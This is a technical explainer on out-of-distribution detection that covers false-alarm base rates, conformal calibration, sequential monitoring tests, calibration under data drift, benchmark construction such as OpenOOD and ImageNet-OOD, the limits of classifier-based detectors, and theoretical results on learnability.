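When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a 5% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector misses 33% of those, as the energy score did on average with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. The detector would flag 67 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 familiar inputs | 495 | 9,405 |
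| 100 unfamiliar inputs | 67 | 33 |

Only 67 of the 562 alarms (about 12%) are correct. On a balanced benchmark with 5,000 inputs of each kind, the same detector and threshold would raise 250 false alarms and 3,350 correct ones, so 93% of the alarms would be correct.

False alarms can cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore the detector, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 50 false alarms. If the detector still caught 67 unfamiliar inputs, 58% of its alarms would be correct, but a detector normally catches fewer with a stricter threshold.

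### Conformal calibration

The quantile in step 3 is an estimate, and with little data it can be a poor one. Conformal calibration adds a small correction that turns it into a guarantee. It compares a new score s with n calibration scores and computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means the input is unfamiliar, and the detector flags the input if p is at most the chosen false-alarm rate α. For example, nine calibration scores might be 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.8, 3.1, 3.6 and 4.4.

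| New score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | Alarm at α = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 | no |
| 3.9 | 1 | 0.2 | yes |
| 5.0 | 0 | 0.1 | yes |

This is the same as setting the threshold at 3.6, the eighth-lowest of the nine scores. In general, the threshold is the k-th lowest of n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If the new input is familiar, its score is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it has a 20% chance of landing in the top two. The argument doesn't depend on how the score works or how the data are distributed.

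With nine calibration scores, p cannot be below 0.1, so a detector set to α = 0.05 would never raise an alarm. A 5% false-alarm rate needs at least 19 scores, and a 1% rate needs at least 99.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that someone might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines the false-alarm rate for a single set. With continuous scores, the actual rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For the nine scores above, the actual rate has a 20% chance of exceeding 30%. With 100 scores and a target of 10%, the rate exceeds 15% for roughly one calibration set in twenty. It is very unlikely to exceed 12% with 1,600 scores and the same target.

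An unrepresentative calibration set can push the false-alarm rate above its target, and aiming for a lower rate when setting the threshold makes this less likely. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below the target with a stated probability. With 1,000 calibration scores, for example, aiming for 4.1% keeps the actual rate below 5% for nine calibration sets in ten.

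The 5% bound on false alarms does not guarantee that the detector will catch any unfamiliar inputs. A detector that ignores its input and outputs a random number meets the bound exactly and misses 95% of unfamiliar inputs. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) claims to guarantee a detection rate, but it calibrates only on familiar transitions, which can bound false alarms but not misses.

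Conformal p-values can also help with the base-rate problem. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) recommends controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, takes the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure controls the false discovery rate with conformal p-values even though they all share one calibration set, again on average over calibration sets.

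Limiting the share of alarms that are false requires far more calibration data, however. To raise 67 alarms among 10,000 inputs with at most 10% of them false, the 67th-smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.00067, and a p-value that small requires about 1,500 calibration scores. The basic procedure also needs the whole batch of inputs at once, and Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions for inputs arriving one at a time are more conservative.

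### False alarms over a sequence

A policy's monitor produces a score at every step, so small error rates add up. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and independent steps, a familiar episode of 200 steps has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, consecutive scores tend to be similar, so false alarms cluster in fewer episodes, but the average is still two per episode. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a threshold that gives about one false alarm every three hours on data sampled every 10 seconds, which is one in 1,080 samples, or eight a day.

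The conformal guarantee doesn't hold when the threshold is calibrated on individual steps, because each step depends on the history before it, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains. The remedy is to calibrate on whole episodes, using the highest score in each familiar episode as its calibration score. With 50 episodes and a target of 10%, the threshold is the 46th-lowest of these scores, and at most 10% of new familiar episodes will raise any alarm. Steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, as long as the episodes are exchangeable.

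The drawback is that an episode of 200 steps now counts as one data point. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, calibrated their robot monitor FIPER on ten successful runs per real-world task and averaged its results over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. With ten runs, conformal calibration can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

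**Thresholds that vary with time.** Scores often change over an episode in a regular way. A robot's may be low while it approaches an object and higher while it grasps it, so a single threshold has to be high enough for the grasp and is then too lenient during the approach. Römer and colleagues instead use part of their calibration runs to find the average score at each step and the rest to find how far a run strays above that average. Because the width of this band comes from whole runs, the false-alarm bound still applies to the whole episode. A simpler method takes a separate quantile at each step, which loses the bound. These are their averages over five robot tasks:

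| Threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, from each run's peak | 59% | 13% |
| Band around the average | 72% | 16% |
| Separate quantile at each step | 91% | 35% |

The simple method caught the most failures, but it also flagged about a third of the successful runs. The bound doesn't cover all the successful runs, since some took place under unfamiliar conditions. Thresholds that depend on elapsed time become unreliable late in an episode, because few calibration runs last that long.

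**Sliding windows.** A monitor can average the last few scores instead of judging each one separately. With a window of five, a single score of 8 among four scores of 1 gives an average of 2.4, while five scores of 3.5 average 3.5. With a threshold of 3, only the sustained rise triggers an alarm. Römer and colleagues found that judging single steps flagged most successful runs, and that using a window greatly reduced these false alarms and added little delay. Adding up all the scores since the start worked less well. It detected failures late, largely because failed runs last longer and so build up higher totals.

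**The cumulative-sum test.** This test, which Page introduced in 1954, also adds up evidence but forgets it when the scores return to normal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning, gives it as

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − v − k)

Here e_t is the score at step t, v is its average on familiar data and k is a slack term that absorbs small fluctuations. The detector raises an alarm when g_t exceeds a threshold h. With v = 1, k = 0.5 and h = 3:

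| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score e_t | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Sum g_t | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The alarm comes at step 7, after three moderately high scores in a row. A threshold on single scores, if set high enough to avoid an alarm on the spike at step 3, would not have triggered one on the later rise either. In exchange, the test is weak at detecting brief anomalies.

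Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. A small added delay makes false alarms much rarer when each increment is a log-likelihood ratio between the unfamiliar and familiar distributions, which needs no slack term. Setting h = log γ then makes the average time to a false alarm at least γ steps, according to the classical result in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the test to decide when a language model can stop reasoning. For γ = 10,000, h is 9.2, and detection takes about 18 steps if each unfamiliar step adds 0.5 on average. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer raises h to 13.8 and adds only about nine steps.

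People rarely know both distributions, so they need another way to choose h. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) uses the episode method, setting h to the 46th-lowest of 50 peaks of the cumulative sum. This method handles runs of any length without aligning them. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a different threshold for each driving mode, which detects changes sooner than a single threshold does at the same false-alarm rate. After an alarm, its method resets the sum to zero and keeps monitoring.

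**Betting on p-values.** Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a conformal alternative for streams with no natural end. The method starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by εp^(ε−1), where p is the current p-value and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. On familiar data the stake is not expected to grow, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start would bring the stake to 125 and trigger the alarm.

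This bound holds only if each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones, which a single fixed calibration set doesn't ensure. The stake also tends to shrink while the data are familiar, so a change after a long familiar period takes much longer to detect. Restarting the bet at intervals reduces this delay.

### When familiar data drift

None of these guarantees hold when familiar data drift, for example because a camera ages or the seasons change. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measured the effect in 96 settings with image, text and document data. Detectors calibrated on training data for a false-alarm rate of 10% had a rate of 19.4% on familiar test data. A rise in the share of inputs that exceed the threshold can be an early sign of drift, but an increase in real anomalies causes the same rise.

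Reweighting the old calibration scores is enough if the mix of familiar inputs has changed but each kind still looks the same. Suppose 10% of the calibration images show night scenes but half of the deployment images do. Each night score then gets a weight of 5 and each day score a weight of 0.56. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that reweighting can't work for conditions missing from the calibration data. *WATCH* (2025) combines reweighting with the betting approach so that the monitor adapts to mild shifts and raises an alarm on severe ones.

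Other kinds of drift require replacing the calibration data. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a method that tests for drift, then calibrates on the most recent stretch of data that appears stable, while still training on older data. The method assumes that the correct answers for past inputs become known. A deployed OOD detector usually gets no such feedback, so nobody knows which recent inputs were familiar.

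Recalibrating on all recent inputs, including anomalies, raises the threshold and makes the detector miss more anomalies. Suppose 1,000 recent inputs include 30 anomalies with the 30 highest scores, and the target false-alarm rate is 2%. The threshold then falls at about the 20th-highest score, so the detector would miss about a third of similar anomalies. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found the same pattern in image data in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. With a target of 1% and a calibration set containing 5% outliers, the actual false-alarm rate was only 0.4%, and a clean set would have let the detector catch almost twice as many outliers.

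Recalibrating only on inputs that raised no alarm causes the opposite error. If the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and the next calibration set contains only the other 95%, the new threshold flags 9.75%. By the tenth such threshold, the rate would be 40%. Bashari and colleagues tested one round of this by removing the highest-scoring 5% of their calibration set, and the false-alarm rate rose to 3.6%. They propose having people label the 50 highest-scoring calibration inputs and removing only the true outliers, which kept the rate at 0.8% and recovered most of the lost detections.

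Some detectors update continuously without labels by adding inputs to a stored bank of examples and comparing new inputs with it. Balachandran shows that errors in the bank can compound. Once a few familiar inputs enter a bank of "unfamiliar" examples, similar familiar inputs look unfamiliar too and join the bank. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and came in bursts, familiar inputs ended up making up more than 90% of the bank, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Balachandran proposes judging every candidate against a frozen set of known familiar data rather than against the bank.

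Without labels, no method can always distinguish anomalies from drift in familiar data. If 145 of 1,000 recent inputs have unusually high scores, all 1,000 may be familiar inputs that have drifted, or 50 of the 145 may be anomalies that look just like the most unusual familiar inputs. The scores are the same in both cases, so a detector has to treat them the same way. If it may flag at most 10% of familiar inputs, it can flag only 100 of the 145 in the first case, so it catches at most 69% of the anomalies in the second, on average.

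Balachandran's own recalibration method accepts this loss. Suppose an operator assumes that at most 20% of recent inputs are unfamiliar. Flagging the highest-scoring 8% of all inputs then keeps the false-alarm rate within 10%, because even if all the flagged inputs were familiar, they would be at most a tenth of the familiar inputs, which make up at least 80% of the total. The version Balachandran tested estimates the unfamiliar share from the data and adds a margin for sampling error. It kept false alarms within the target in all 1,695 tests with drift, and its median detection rate was 67% of what an ideal threshold would have achieved.

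## Testing a detector and knowing its limits

A tester can set a threshold with a bounded false-alarm rate using only familiar data, but needs unfamiliar data to measure what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses. That share depends heavily on which unfamiliar data the tester picks. While building OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets, so the papers' scores are hard to compare.

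### Building a fair test

Most detectors have settings to tune, and someone who tunes them on the test outliers will get a result that probably won't hold for new ones. Zhang and colleagues describe leaks of this kind as pervasive. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore uses separate outliers for training, tuning and testing. This is the split for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Purpose | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
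|---|---|---|
| Training | 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs from 597 ImageNet classes (optional) |
| Tuning | 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 photographs from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| Testing, near | 9,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 and the rest of Tiny ImageNet |
| Testing, far | The same 9,000 | Digits, house numbers, textures and scenes |

Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The outliers for training, tuning and testing have no classes in common. In the first version of OpenOOD, however, some training outliers belonged to the same classes as the test outliers, so a detector trained on them only had to recognise categories it had already learned to reject.

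The split isn't perfect, because for ImageNet the tuning outliers and one of the test sets both come from OpenImage-O. The images differ, but the tuned settings may still suit that source better than others.

Testers also have to remove images of familiar objects from the unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes because they overlapped with CIFAR classes. If 10% of a test's "unfamiliar" images really show familiar classes, a perfect detector would score those images like any other familiar ones, so its AUROC would be 0.95 and its FPR95 9.5%. A detector that did better would be responding to something other than the class.

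Resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet cause the opposite problem, because their images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. Zhang and colleagues exclude them for this reason, but resized LSUN is one of the six datasets averaged in the energy score's headline result on CIFAR-10. For near cases, Zhang and colleagues include outliers from the same source as the familiar data, which keeps covariate shift low. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from 80 Million Tiny Images.

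Separating classes is harder for ImageNet, whose labels come from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Some earlier test sets counted "pastry dough" as unfamiliar even though ImageNet has a class for dough. To avoid this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the standard thousand classes come. They removed several kinds of class:

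- The thousand familiar classes, along with every class above or below them in the hierarchy.
- All organisms, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. It doesn't list cattle under herbivores, for instance.
- Classes that a network might reasonably treat as familiar. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably just an unusual example of a known category.
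- Classes that people can't tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins.

Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing the final 637 classes by hand and another six removing images that looked mislabelled. The resulting 31,807 images differ from ImageNet in content but hardly at all in how people collected them. However, the set contains no organisms, so it can't show how well a detector would recognise a new species.

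### No method wins everywhere

OpenOOD v1.5 covers about 40 methods. These are some of the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report, with the near-OOD result first and the far-OOD result second.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
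| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 / 0.904 | 0.808 / 0.804 | 0.774 / 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
| Training to predict rotations | 0.927 / 0.966 | 0.764 / 0.884 | 0.765 / 0.900 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.883 / 0.814 | not tested |

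ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour method does well on CIFAR-10 but worse than MSP on near outliers for ImageNet. Many of the smaller differences mean little. For example, the energy score leads MSP by half a point on far outliers for CIFAR-10, but its results had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points over three training runs.

Detection has improved mostly on far outliers, which are easier to detect. On ImageNet, ASH beats MSP by 10.5 points on far outliers but only 2.2 points on near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mainly used far datasets when designing their methods.

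The results of outlier exposure can depend heavily on how closely the test outliers resemble the training outliers. On CIFAR-100 it raises AUROC on near outliers by 8 points over MSP, but half of the near test is Tiny ImageNet, which closely resembles the training outliers. On far outliers it does slightly worse than the relative Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, which use no training outliers.

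The network and its training matter as much as the score. AugMix, a data augmentation that trains on altered versions of each image, raised ASH's near AUROC on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822, the best result for any method, but raised MSP's by only 0.015. Two vision transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50, but were not clearly better at detection. ASH and ReAct did much worse on them than on ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most scores were designed around older convolutional networks.

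### New classes and new styles

All of these tests treat only new classes as unfamiliar, and their familiar images are ordinary photographs. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test also counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as familiar, including corrupted photographs, drawings and other restyled images from ImageNet-R, and a newer collection of ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, this change lowers the near-OOD AUROC of most methods by more than 10 points. MSP, for example, drops from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, which groups the classes into a two-level hierarchy, drops the least, from 0.729 to 0.662.

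Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure because they count a blurry dog as familiar. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% on the ordinary photographs to 54% on the mixture. Averly and Chao define a detector's task as rejecting the images that the classifier gets wrong, so some of these "false alarms" are correct by their definition.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 networks and found that many detectors respond more to a change of style than to a change of class. The table shows average AUROCs for seven of the detectors. In the first two columns, the familiar images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the third, they are restyled images of known classes. In the last, the detector has to separate correct predictions from errors, and every new-class image counts as an error.

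| Score | OpenImage-O as unfamiliar | ImageNet-OOD as unfamiliar | Restyled known classes against ImageNet-OOD | Correct predictions against errors, with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.869 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.831 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.825 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 | 0.810 |
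| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.550 |

Every value in the third column is below 0.5, so the detectors usually score a drawing of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of a new one. MSP is closest to chance. The first two columns suggest that some earlier progress came from differences in how people collected the images. ASH leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beats MSP by a full point.

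Yang and colleagues tested whether restyled images are easier to detect only because they are farther from the training data. They measured how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet photograph, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other images, and compared groups of restyled and new-class images at similar distances. The energy score, ViM and ReAct still detected the restyled images more easily than the new-class ones. They also zoomed in on one photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still recognised with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, all the detectors ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. Afterwards, MSP ranked it above 95% of them, energy above 84% and ReAct above 61%.

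They also ran the detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar data, so a sensible detector should perform at chance. The detectors did so on new-class images, scoring about 0.5. But they consistently rated blurred photographs less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs more familiar. Since the networks hadn't learned anything, these responses must come from their structure and the low-level properties of the images.

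The last column of the table helps explain why newer scores can look better than MSP without catching more mistakes. The largest logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at finding new classes but loses by 2.8 points at finding errors. *ImageNet-OOD* traces this difference to misclassified ImageNet photographs. The two scores rank new-class images almost identically, but the largest logit ranks misclassified photographs of known classes as more familiar than MSP does. This improves its result in a test of new classes, where those photographs should rank as familiar, but worsens it in a test of errors, where they should be flagged.

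### Saturation and vision-language models

Benchmarks with far outliers are approaching their ceiling, with AUROCs above 0.95 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Near outliers are a different matter, even for much larger networks. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks for *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They included the vision-language model CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from a very large image collection without labels. These are FPR95 figures with ImageNet as the familiar set:

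| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| CLIP, large | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Bigger and more broadly trained networks are clearly better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. But ImageNet-OOD does not look saturated, since even the best result still means accepting 45% of the images from new classes as in-distribution.

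Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP without any training on ImageNet, by having it match each photograph to descriptions of the thousand classes. It was much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier at detecting far outliers, but its results on near ones were mixed. A simple classifier on top of DINOv2's features did better in every comparison. Zhang and colleagues caution that most existing scores don't work with CLIP used this way, so it may be capable of more than their results suggest.

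Large pre-training collections create a new problem for testing, because the network may have been trained on the outliers. When Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, some of those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD with almost no change in classification accuracy. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had probably been trained on the images that the test treats as unfamiliar. CLIP's web-scale training data probably also cover many of the classes in common benchmarks. In such cases, a good result shows that the network can detect when an image doesn't match a list of labels. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that the network would detect objects that are absent from its pre-training data. Testing that would require such objects, which are increasingly hard to find.

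### The case against detectors built on classifiers

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas can't fix the errors that remain. Distance scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is about the label, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. A network can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes both of them from a dog.

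They demonstrated this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Logits can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with high confidence that looked just like its confidence on real trucks.

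A network with only two or three classes may need very few features, so these examples show that the failure is possible but don't show that it is common. Li and colleagues ran a more informative test on ImageNet. Using the features of four ImageNet networks, they trained an "oracle" for each set of outliers. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from both familiar and unfamiliar examples, an advantage no real detector has. It still couldn't fully separate held-out examples when the outliers were difficult, and Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features.

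"Irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. Earlier layers may also contain information that is missing from the last one. But the oracle shows that much of the difficulty comes from the features rather than the choice of score.

The second experiment concerns information that the features contain but the detector fails to use. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. In the two transformers, irrelevant directions accounted for nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

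A real detector can't select directions this way, because the best directions depend on the outliers. Using the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made one transformer better at detecting ImageNet-OOD but much worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only familiar data, brought little or no improvement over the plain Mahalanobis distance on the transformers.

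Logit scores also do poorly when familiar images are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used just these photographs as the familiar set, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs, although "striped" isn't an ImageNet class.

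### Larger models, ensembles and outliers

Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies, larger networks and more varied pre-training. These help a network learn more features, so fewer outliers overlap with familiar inputs, but performance on ImageNet-OOD improved slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best practical score did much worse than the oracle.

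Combining scores didn't reliably improve detection. Adding MSP to the Mahalanobis distance, after putting them on the same scale, improved detection of textures on some networks but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

They object to ensembles because disagreement between the models reflects a lack of training data. As the familiar data grow, the plausible models become more alike and disagree less, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this with an approximate Bayesian method, which, like an ensemble, considers many possible weights. The method was applied to a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks on top of fixed ResNet-18 features. With more training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single model.

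This argument is convincing for a small classifier on fixed features, but less so for an ensemble of whole networks. Familiar data only determine what a network does on familiar inputs. If a feature is zero in every training example, no amount of such data will determine its weight, and the ensemble's members can still disagree when the feature appears. Whether they do depends on their architecture and training, so more data won't necessarily make an ensemble useless.

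Li and colleagues used outlier exposure to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the 597 ImageNet classes from OpenOOD as outliers. The network got better at detecting most new classes, though not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. But its accuracy on covariate-shifted images of known classes fell by more than 10%. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of images apparently also makes it less accurate on unusual images of known classes. Li and colleagues also report a significant drop in accuracy on ordinary images, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.4 points with the same outliers and type of network. Testing only on ordinary images could therefore miss most of the loss of accuracy.

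Giving the classifier an extra class for "anything else" had a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Classifier-based detectors can still be useful even though they measure unfamiliarity only indirectly, because features and logits often change when an input is unfamiliar, as the results on far outliers show. Pre-training strengthens this connection, and Li and colleagues recommend it. But their criticism means that a good benchmark result may not carry over to other kinds of outliers.

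How strongly the criticism applies also depends on what the detector is for. A detector meant to catch classification errors can reasonably measure whether the network is unsure about the label, and MSP does comparatively well at catching these errors. Someone who knows which outliers to expect, such as the common defects in a factory's products, can collect examples and train on them. The criticism is strongest against a detector meant to recognise any new class without having seen examples. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but that probability depends on what the other distribution is.

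### What a detector can learn from familiar data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use learning theory to describe this problem more precisely in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They consider a learner that must produce a detector from familiar examples. Detection is learnable for a collection of distributions if, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in the collection, the detector's error approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples grows.

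If the collection includes every possible pair, detection isn't learnable. The simplest obstacle is overlap. Take three kinds of input:

| Kind of input | Share of familiar inputs | Share of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 0% | 50% |

Suppose the input space has three regions, A, B and C. Familiar inputs are split evenly between A and B, and unfamiliar inputs are split evenly between B and C. A detector should accept A and reject C, but it will make errors whether it accepts or rejects B. If 10% of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, accepting B gives an error rate of 5% and rejecting it gives 45%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the two figures swap. The training data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which choice is better.

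AUROC has a similar problem, even though it doesn't depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are half A and half B, and unfamiliar inputs are all A. A detector that ranks B as more familiar than A gets an AUROC of 0.75, the best possible. If the unfamiliar inputs are all B, the same ranking gets 0.25. Again, we can't tell from the training data which case applies.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, and a learner could in principle accept only the exact images it has seen. But there are about 10^7,398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so this guarantee has no practical value.

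Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a stronger negative result that holds for any type of detector. Their argument involves detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If every unfamiliar input is the excluded number, a finite set of familiar numbers isn't enough to identify it. A detector that accepted all new numbers would miss every unfamiliar input, while one that rejected them all would flag nearly every familiar input.

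If α is the share of unfamiliar inputs, no learner can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α). With α = 0.1, this is 9%. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 10%, so the best guarantee any learner could give is at most one percentage point better.

Stronger assumptions can restore a guarantee. The weaker of the two forms that Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish guarantees that the learner eventually succeeds, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need. In the stronger form, a known number of examples is enough for every pair of distributions in the collection.

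| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Does the learner eventually succeed? | Is the number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are at least a known distance apart | yes | only if the familiar data fit within a known diameter |
| One of the two densities changes smoothly, within a known limit | yes | only if the familiar data fit within a known diameter |
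| The familiar region is convex | not with two or more dimensions | not with two or more dimensions |
| The familiar region is convex and the familiar data have a density | yes | not with two or more dimensions |

If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the learner can accept anything within τ of a training example. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. The region's diameter must also be limited, because familiar data could otherwise consist of any number of separate clusters. With a million equally common clusters and 1,000 training examples, the detector would flag at least 99.9% of familiar inputs. Even with a known diameter, the number of examples needed can be enormous, because dividing each of 100 features into ten ranges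 gives 10^100 cells to fill.

**Smooth densities.** If the density of unfamiliar inputs is zero at familiar inputs and can't change abruptly, it must be low near them. Suppose inputs lie on a line and this density rises by at most 1 per unit of distance. Then at most 1% of unfamiliar inputs lie within 0.1 of any familiar point. If the familiar data span a length of 10, about 50 intervals of width 0.2 cover them, so a learner that accepts everything in those intervals misses at most 50% of unfamiliar inputs. With intervals a tenth as wide, the learner needs 500 of them, but each contains at most 0.01% of unfamiliar inputs, so it misses at most 5%. However, it needs more examples to cover the familiar data with these narrower intervals.

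In a convex region, every point on a straight line between two familiar inputs is also familiar, so the learner can accept the whole area enclosed by its training examples. This fails if nearly all the familiar data lie on a circle and only a few points fall inside it. The shape enclosed by any finite set of examples touches the circle only at those examples, so the detector flags almost every new familiar input. Requiring the familiar data to have a density rules this case out, because a curve has no area and therefore has zero probability.

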